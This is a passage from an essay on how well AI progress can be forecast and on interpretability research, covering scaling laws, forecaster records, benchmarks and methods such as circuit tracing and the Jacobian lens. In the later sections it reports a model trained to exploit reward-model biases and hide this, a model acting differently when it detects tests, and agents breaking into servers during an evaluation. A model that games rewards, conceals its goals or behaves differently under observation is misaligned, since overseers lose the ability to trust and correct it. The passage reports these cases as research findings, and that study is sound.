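Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the strongest wrong option 0.01. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the right option has doubled, perhaps exactly as a developer predicted, but the model now answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probability of each wrong option, which varies by several orders of magnitude.

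This complicates the earlier advice to use smoother scores. The Brier score doesn't jump at a pass mark, but it still depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it restored almost none of the lost predictability.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier project to see how often forecasts from loss work. Scores followed a simple curve on 18 of the tests (39%). As models improved, scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

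Small decisions by researchers also changed the results. In one comparison, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training collections looked better. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects. They think better techniques might solve some of these problems.

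Their later work supports that hope, at least for loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after trying many training settings at each size. They found an accurate law with 256 settings but could see none with 4. Some apparent unpredictability therefore came from careless tuning. They still advise against relying on long extrapolations from such small models, because small errors compound.

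### Two methods from 2026

Forecasters can also predict how well the best models built with a given amount of computation will perform, rather than how one particular model will. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results from thousands of publicly available models. For each amount of computation, they estimated the level that 98% of models score below, and fitted an S-shaped curve to those estimates. They then checked whether a curve fitted to older models still held for newer ones.

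On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a two-point error is large here, because it can mean that 4% of models are above the curve instead of 2%. Across all six tests, the curve's average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored computation. The tests covered only amounts of computation that the older models had already reached, so they checked whether forecasts stay accurate over time but not the harder case of larger models.

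Mathematics did not follow this pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach on a set of hard competition problems rose from about 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based on model size alone would have missed nearly all of the gain in mathematics, since the size did not change. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in attainable scores to better methods, and they warn that a new kind of training or architecture could also raise them on other tests.

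Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to get an earlier signal from the model. They gave it an expert's solution and recorded how well it predicted each successive token. A model's predictions may improve before its answers do, just as a student may recognise the next step of a proof before she can finish the proof herself.

Patel and colleagues tested this method on one model with 7 billion parameters, using results from early in its training to forecast its scores after about 18 times as much computation. The typical error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on computation. But the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. On one of the others, its error was 6.9 points, while the forecast based on computation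 was almost exact. They also point out that they studied a single training run and did not try to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests, which matter more to a dispute about superintelligence.

### What people expected in 2022

Human forecasters can consider factors that a scaling formula leaves out, such as new methods and larger budgets. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted risks and technological developments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

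Three of the questions were about AI tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU, and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
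| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The three outcomes were far from independent, because better language models raise all three scores at once. It therefore makes more sense to count these misses as one large mistake than as three. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 740 that all three would happen (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00135). Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

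The institute chose its questions before anyone knew the answers, so this record would have included disappointments, which a list of surprising abilities leaves out. Forecasters underestimated progress on all three tests, which is a reason to raise one's best guess about AI progress. It is less clear how far to raise it, because these are written tests with known answers, and a forecaster who was badly wrong about them could still have been right about how soon AI would run a company.

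The institute now repeats the exercise with a continuing survey. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. But the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

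The mathematics question may resolve early. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presents 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The same model was behind a claim the company made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems. OpenAI warns that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors, so forecasters should wait for mathematicians to examine them.

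The panel may be underestimating progress again, as in 2022. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert's forecasts of progress are substantially too low. Yet in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert still did not expect AGI until 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century.

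Some of the panel's answers are also hard to interpret. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each description as the best match. The answers are therefore forecasts of a vote, so someone certain that progress will be moderate should still answer 25% for rapid if they expect a quarter of the panel to choose it. The institute's report and its post *Introducing LEAP* had treated such answers as probabilities, and the institute revised both after criticism. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) also objects that even the "slow" description is close to AGI, which left people who expected much less progress with no option that matched their view.

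### A smooth index and a sudden score

Forecasts of overall progress have done better than forecasts of single tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best score 13 months later would be about 166. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that it was 167.

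The agreement is partly hindsight, because Epoch's estimate of the rate used data up to December 2025. Even with a smooth index, a forecaster would have had to anticipate that the rate would increase. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, a pace of about 9 points a year. Projecting that pace to September 2026 would have given about 159, some eight points too low.

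Scores on a single test can change far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in Chollet's series, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out what to do. Humans can solve all of them. The best score at the test's release in March 2026 was 0.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup on 3 September, according to the organisation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

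A simple model makes it clear how both kinds of progress can happen together. Let I be a system's value on the index, D the value at which it would score 50% on a given test, and k how sharply that test separates weaker systems from stronger ones:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(I − D)))

At 15 points a year, *I* rises by 7.5 points in six months. That raises a score of 40% to about 58% on a broad test with a *k* of 0.1, and a score of 0.5% to 63% on a test with a *k* of 0.775. The same steady gain has a larger effect on the second test because many of its problems are similarly difficult, so systems start to solve most of them at about the same time.

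This shows that the two records are compatible. It doesn't show that ARC-AGI-3 works this way, and developers may have found a technique that helps specifically with interactive environments. The software around a model certainly matters. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a different ARC Prize setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. In March the index would have been little help in predicting the jump, because a score near zero gives almost no information about D, and a system that fails nearly everything could be anywhere from seven to seventy points short of success.

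Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a single common factor extracted from many test results can be mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns used a different set of results from the one behind Epoch's index. But if the same is true of Epoch's index, it rises smoothly partly because companies have steadily increased what they put into training, and forecasting it also means forecasting their budgets.

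### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems by using human working time as its unit. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

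METR's table also allows two quite different forecasts. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about 182 days after GPT-5. At the slower rate, its horizon would be about 7 hours (214 minutes × 2^(182/196)), and at the faster rate, nearly 15. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the measured value at about 12 hours. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, fall between the two, at around four months.

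METR attaches large caveats to these figures. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. It has too few tasks that are long enough, so nobody can tell from this measure whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed since then. A horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that a system can replace a person for two working days, because the system fails half the tasks of that length and most jobs are less tidy than METR's tasks.

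### Checking a sceptical prediction

The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not clearly outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that the best people are already near the limit of what is possible at these tasks.

The half of the prediction about persuasion has done badly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Read strictly, the prediction could still be right, because although donating to charity costs money, many donors are glad they gave, and persuading someone to reveal a password might be much harder. The reasoning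 behind the prediction holds up less well, because if professional canvassers had been close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI could not have done nearly three times as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with people assisted by AI, so they could answer that a canvasser who used the AI's arguments might well match the AI. But that would concede that the AI had produced better arguments than trained people had.

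In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions built from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. When asked which of several approaches would lead to an advance, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

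All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of nine and a half months for GPT-5.4. The design of the test exaggerates this error, so it is not directly comparable with the errors of the human forecasters of 2022. Every advance in the date questions had already happened by March 2026. A sensible forecaster who thinks a result might come in 2025 or take until 2030 will look too pessimistic if the questions cover only results that came early. Wu and colleagues compared the models with chance and with one another, whereas the prediction concerns trained humans and geopolitics. GPT-5.4 is also no longer OpenAI's best model.

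ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes the conclusions people have drawn from it. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that those are mostly short-term and drawn from regularly updated data. Predicting next week's value of a statistic is a different skill from judging whether a ceasefire will hold for a year. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company argues for combining superforecasters with AI, which is close to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. The objection about short-term questions is fair, but it will weaken as the longer-term questions resolve.

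### Where the trend ends

No record of past forecasts can show where progress will stop, because a trend with a distant ceiling looks almost the same as one without a ceiling until it gets close. Suppose that some measure of ability starts at 1 and would double at regular intervals if nothing held it back. The last column gives the same trend with a ceiling of 1,000, which slows growth gradually:

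| Doublings | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 |

After four doublings, the two trends differ by less than 2%, much less than the correction METR made in March. After seven, they differ by 11%, which measurement error could still explain. By the thirteenth, one is nine times the other. Forecasts extrapolated from the early data would have been right for years under either assumption, so their success would have been no evidence for one over the other.

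AI's past results can rule out limits it has already passed, and can make it reasonable to expect another year of similar progress. But most tests can't detect superintelligence, because people wrote the questions and the highest possible score is 100%. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's software doesn't show how much harder a test the same system could have passed.

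## Experiments that look inside language models

Extrapolating test scores doesn't show what produces them. The alternative is to look inside the network and work out how it computes its answers. Supporters of Position A claim that nobody can do this well enough to tell what a larger model will be able to do, while supporters of Position B expect the explanations to come with time. So far, researchers have explained a few very small networks almost completely. In commercial models, they can read and alter some of the intermediate steps, but most of the computation is still unexplained.

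### Probes, ablation and patching

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector in a series of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information about the noun it refers to. Other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), process the information at each position. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every text, whereas the parameters stay the same after training.

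The cheapest way to find out whether activations contain some piece of information is a probe. To test for tense, a researcher collects activations from sentences in the past tense and the present tense, and fits a formula to tell them apart:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the vector of activations, w is a vector of fitted weights, b is a fitted constant, and p is the estimated probability that the sentence is in the past tense. If the formula works on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense, but the model may not use that information. Similarly, a listener can judge a car's speed from its engine noise, but muffling the noise would not slow the car.

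Researchers have to interfere with a model to find out what it uses. In ablation, they remove a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts, and see whether the output gets worse. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a model might complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If copying one activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" changes the answer to "Paris", that activation carries information about the location.

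### Sparse autoencoders

A typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard for researchers to interpret the model one neuron at a time. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a very large dictionary:

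f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The vector h holds the model's activations, and f lists how strongly each feature is present. W₁ and W₂ are matrices of fitted numbers, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of fitted constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, ĥ, is the reconstruction of h. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths fᵢ, weighted by the number λ.

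Suppose h is (2, 1.1) and the dictionary has one feature for each coordinate. The description of h can use either both features, with strengths 2 and 1, or only the first, with strength 2. If λ is 0.1, the squared error plus the penalty is 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.31 with both features and 1.21 + 0.2 = 1.41 with one, so keeping both is better. If λ is 2, the totals are 6.01 and 5.21, so dropping the second feature is better. A heavier penalty therefore gives a shorter list of features that is easier to read but leaves out more of what the model computed.

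People then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. The labels can be wrong, and nobody can label the part of h that the reconstruction misses.

### A network that adds by turning a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains almost completely how one small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 = 150 − 113 = 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

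The network treats each number as an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a becomes the angle wa. The network then does the following:

1. It converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

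3. For every possible answer c, it computes

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

   which equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.
4. It does this for five values of k at once, adds up the results, and gives the answer with the highest total.

The network never has to subtract 113, because 150 and 37 are the same point on the circle. Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into the network. It needs several values of k to separate the right answer clearly from the others. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, against 1 for 37. With equal weight on each of the five values the network uses (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

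To check that the network takes these steps, Nanda and colleagues altered them. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the network's 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. When they removed the ten patterns of activity that carry the five waves, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) produced by giving every answer an equal chance.

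They then used the explanation to track how the network changed during training, with two new measures. The first was the network's loss when they kept only the five frequencies, which shows how well the trigonometric method works by itself. The second was its loss on the training sums when they removed those frequencies, which shows how much it still relies on memorised answers. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric method developed steadily, while the ordinary loss on unseen sums stayed flat. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only after that, as the network lost its memorised answers. It lost them because training penalised large parameters and the trigonometric method needed smaller ones.

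The ability had been forming for about 8,000 passes before the test scores suddenly rose. A finer score of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues used would not have revealed this, because the loss on unseen sums, a continuous measure, also fell suddenly. The gradual change was visible only inside the network. The result also comes close to what Krakauer and colleagues require of a claim about emergence, because a network with more than 200,000 parameters could eventually be described much more simply, in terms of five frequencies.

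This explanation came after the fact, however. Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so nobody could have calculated them during the first run. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come, though three years later Howe did predict when another simple ability, induction, would appear. The jump also required a penalty on large parameters or some similar constraint, and it did not occur when there was enough training data for the network to improve on the training sums and the unseen sums together.

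*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same method, using the same trigonometric identities, in a very different network, an image generator that had learned to do such sums with pictures. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies had found that changing the training settings could produce different circuits for the same sums. That paper looks for a more abstract description that would cover them all. Until researchers have one they trust, they can't assume that two networks with the same answers work the same way.

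### From sums to sentences

Language has fewer neat regularities than modular arithmetic, and explanations of how models process it have been messier. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to". The answer is "Anna", the indirect object. Roughly, some parts of the model detect that "Tom" has occurred twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI points out that this circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit uses over 1,500 channels for one simple pattern, even without including the MLP layers.

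Three years later, Anthropic applied a more automated method, circuit tracing, to a commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out the details:

1. Researchers train a "replacement model", in which 30 million features take over the work of the MLP neurons. The features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they imitate what the MLP layers do and do not merely reconstruct one vector.
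2. They run the replacement model on a prompt. Wherever its activations differ from the original's, they add an "error node" to make up the difference. They copy the attention patterns from the original model.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and draw the results as a graph, leaving out the small contributions.
4. They group related features by hand and label the groups.
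5. They strengthen or suppress those groups in the original model to check that it responds as the graph predicts.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised the connection between the two cities, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph showed it doing both. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended on the intermediate step.

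The model also planned ahead in some poems. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model wrote any of the next line, and suppressing them changed how that next line ended. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model hadn't planned or the method had missed the planning.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement rather than a measured score, so later teams can't easily compare their results with it. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it also can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which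 is often the main thing that needs explaining.

### Networks built to be readable

Developers don't usually train models to be easy to explain, but they could. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models at OpenAI while forcing most of their parameters to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections. The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then gave them 20 simple tasks, each requiring a choice between two ways of continuing a program.

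For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other component was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit from the network severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit closes quotations. In Python, text that starts with a single or double quotation mark has to end with the same kind. Early in the network, one channel becomes active at any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. To close the quotation, an attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The circuit has 12 components and nine connections.

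Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long lists, because two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers tried longer lists, and the model failed, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This result is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than any description of past behaviour, because their explanation led them to a fault they had not been looking for.

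Gao and colleagues call these sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They explained only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they chose those three because they looked simple. They are also trying to link a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that the sparse model can be used to explain the ordinary one, but those results are preliminary.

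### Fewer than 1,500 parameters

Even a tiny network can be very hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. (The centre has no connection with Chollet's ARC puzzles.) The networks the centre has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Given 3, 9 and 5, the answer is the third position.

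The centre has an unusually strict standard for explanations. It asks researchers to work out a network's accuracy by reasoning from its parameters instead of testing it on many examples. For a ten-parameter network that handles lists of two numbers, they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured.

To judge whether an explanation amounts to full understanding, the researchers count, in bits, the surprising facts it relies on. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In the ten-parameter network, checking the signs and sizes of the parameters took 14 bits. The network's output changes at different rates in different regions, and comparing those rates took four more bits. In each of two regions, a pair of rates matched to within one part in 2,048, which adds 11 bits per region because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The total is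 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. Understanding is full if the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the parameters, and the researchers think 40 bits plausibly meets that condition. A catalogue of everything a large network does would fail this test because it would be far longer than the network.

The researchers believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters. The next network they worked on seriously has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They made sense of five of its 16 neurons, including one that holds the largest of the numbers that came before the latest one. Most of the other neurons have denser connections. The researchers used what they had learned to build a better network by hand, which is right 99% of the time. They know a good method for the task, but they can't show that the trained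 network uses it or derive that network's accuracy from its parameters.

GPT-3 had about 400 million times as many parameters as this 432-parameter network, and the Alignment Research Center notes that large language models can easily do the same task. But a network's size isn't a good guide to how hard it is to explain. The network that adds modulo 113 is some 500 times larger than the 432-parameter one, yet it was easier to describe because it exploits a regular structure in its task. The center also sets a higher standard for an explanation than Nanda and colleagues did. Researchers can learn something useful about a chatbot without deriving its exact accuracy from its parameters.

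### Words that a model has not written

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a cheap way to learn something useful about a very large model. Their "Jacobian lens" lists the words that a model's current activations make it more likely to say, either immediately or later. To build it, they measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

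J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

where h is the vector at the chosen layer and h_final is the final layer's vector at the same position in the text or a later one. They then calculated

word probabilities = softmax(W·norm(J·h))

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from effects peculiar to one text.

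When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the lens's list in that order as the computation moved through the layers.

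These word patterns account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but they have most of the effect on this kind of reasoning. In an experiment with 90 questions, the researchers split the representation of each intermediate concept into the part made of word patterns and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. When the researchers also stopped changes to the remainder from spreading back into the word patterns, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time. The percentage of a model's activity that researchers can describe is therefore a poor measure of how much of its reasoning they understand.

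Many other tasks don't depend on these patterns. After a model had read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell in advance which tasks will depend on the word patterns. The lens also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to name, and a list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. The researchers can't make sense of some lists.

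They also tried the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words on the list, and they never appeared for a similar model without that training. However, the researchers using the lens already knew which words to look for. An auditor with no suspicions would have had to notice them among the others.

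### Two strategies

In December 2025, prominent interpretability researchers publicly disagreed about what to aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would look for partial understanding that helps with specific safety problems. Gao, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, argued for continuing to pursue full understanding.

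The DeepMind team was disappointed by how little progress the ambitious approach had made, including in its own work. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, whose significant reconstruction error showed no sign of going away. The team had expected probes built from the autoencoders' features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Networks also "self-repair". When researchers remove one component, others make up for the loss, and the experiment gives a misleading result. Most existing methods also struggle when a large model reasons at length and uses tools over many steps, which is the behaviour that now matters most.

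The team now wants researchers to test their methods on "proxy tasks", which have measurable results and stand in for problems that future models will pose, such as finding a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model. It also advises them to start with the simplest method. Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently when it detected a test, and an adjustment derived from a single pair of prompts worked better than sparse autoencoders. The team still values autoencoders for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

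Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger on a faulty program. A programmer who only prints a few values sees fragments and may misread them, while a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will carry over. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see when it will stop working. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* adds that if developers act on a warning signal from inside a model, they give the model an incentive to hide it, and that deeper understanding may be more robust to this.

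Gao admits that "the strongest metrics we can come up with give a score of precisely zero" for every existing method. One very strict test would be to replace a model's activations with the values that the explanations predict, and require the model to perform as well as before. He is optimistic about the zero because it leaves a lot of room for measurable progress, but he accepts that full understanding may be impossible. Today's methods could be getting closer to full understanding even if people can never achieve it.

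The two sides agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. DeepMind's team calls the ambitious approach "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to abandon it. Gao accepts that progress needs regular tests against reality. They disagree about which tests to trust and how long to wait for results. DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially in the next two to five. Gao hopes researchers will first make a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model, and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

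Results since then have helped both sides. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in sparse models have individually understandable roles, far more than in ordinary models. This supports Gao, who had conceded that randomly chosen neurons and connections were much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, but it doesn't make ordinary models easier to interpret. The failure to explain the 432-parameter network suggests that full understanding is a long way off, although the researchers who tried have not changed their aim. In *Returning to ARC*, the Alignment Research Center's returning executive director calls the center's search for such explanations "an ambitious bet". The Jacobian lens favours DeepMind's strategy, because it takes few resources and gives only a partial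 explanation, yet it found traces of a hidden goal in a model where the researchers already knew the goal.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

By some measures, people understand language models much better than they did a few years ago. In 2022, an explanation of how a model completes one kind of sentence involved more than 1,500 attention channels. Gao says his team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models built for the purpose. Researchers can also find and change intermediate steps in far larger models than before. In 2023 the clearest example was a single-layer network that did one kind of sum, and by July 2026 researchers could redirect the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5 on most of a set of two-step questions.

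There is no sign that the gap is narrowing if the standard is full understanding. The strictest tests still gave a score of zero at the end of 2025, and the largest network that the Alignment Research Center thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters. Meanwhile, the models have kept improving, and nobody has a measure comparable to METR's time horizon that would show whether understanding is keeping up.

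The only claim about understanding that Position A needs is that nobody can predict what a larger successor will be able to do by studying the inside of one model, and this is still true. The explanations above are all of networks that already existed. The best prediction they produced, the failure on long lists, was about a weakness in the model that the researchers had just examined. But Position B is right that the models can be studied, and current methods reveal far more than those of 2022.

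## Unexpected behaviour in recent systems and how it was explained

Position B claims that people come to understand AI after building it. If so, they should be able to explain a system's unexpected behaviour afterwards, and those explanations should help them anticipate what later systems will do. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are a rough check on this. In the first, narrow training on bad examples made models malicious in general. In the second, a model passed safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. In the third, hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's servers during an evaluation. All three are mainly surprises about how systems behave rather than how capable they are, so they bear more on the claim about understanding than on the dispute about superintelligence.

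### Emergent misalignment

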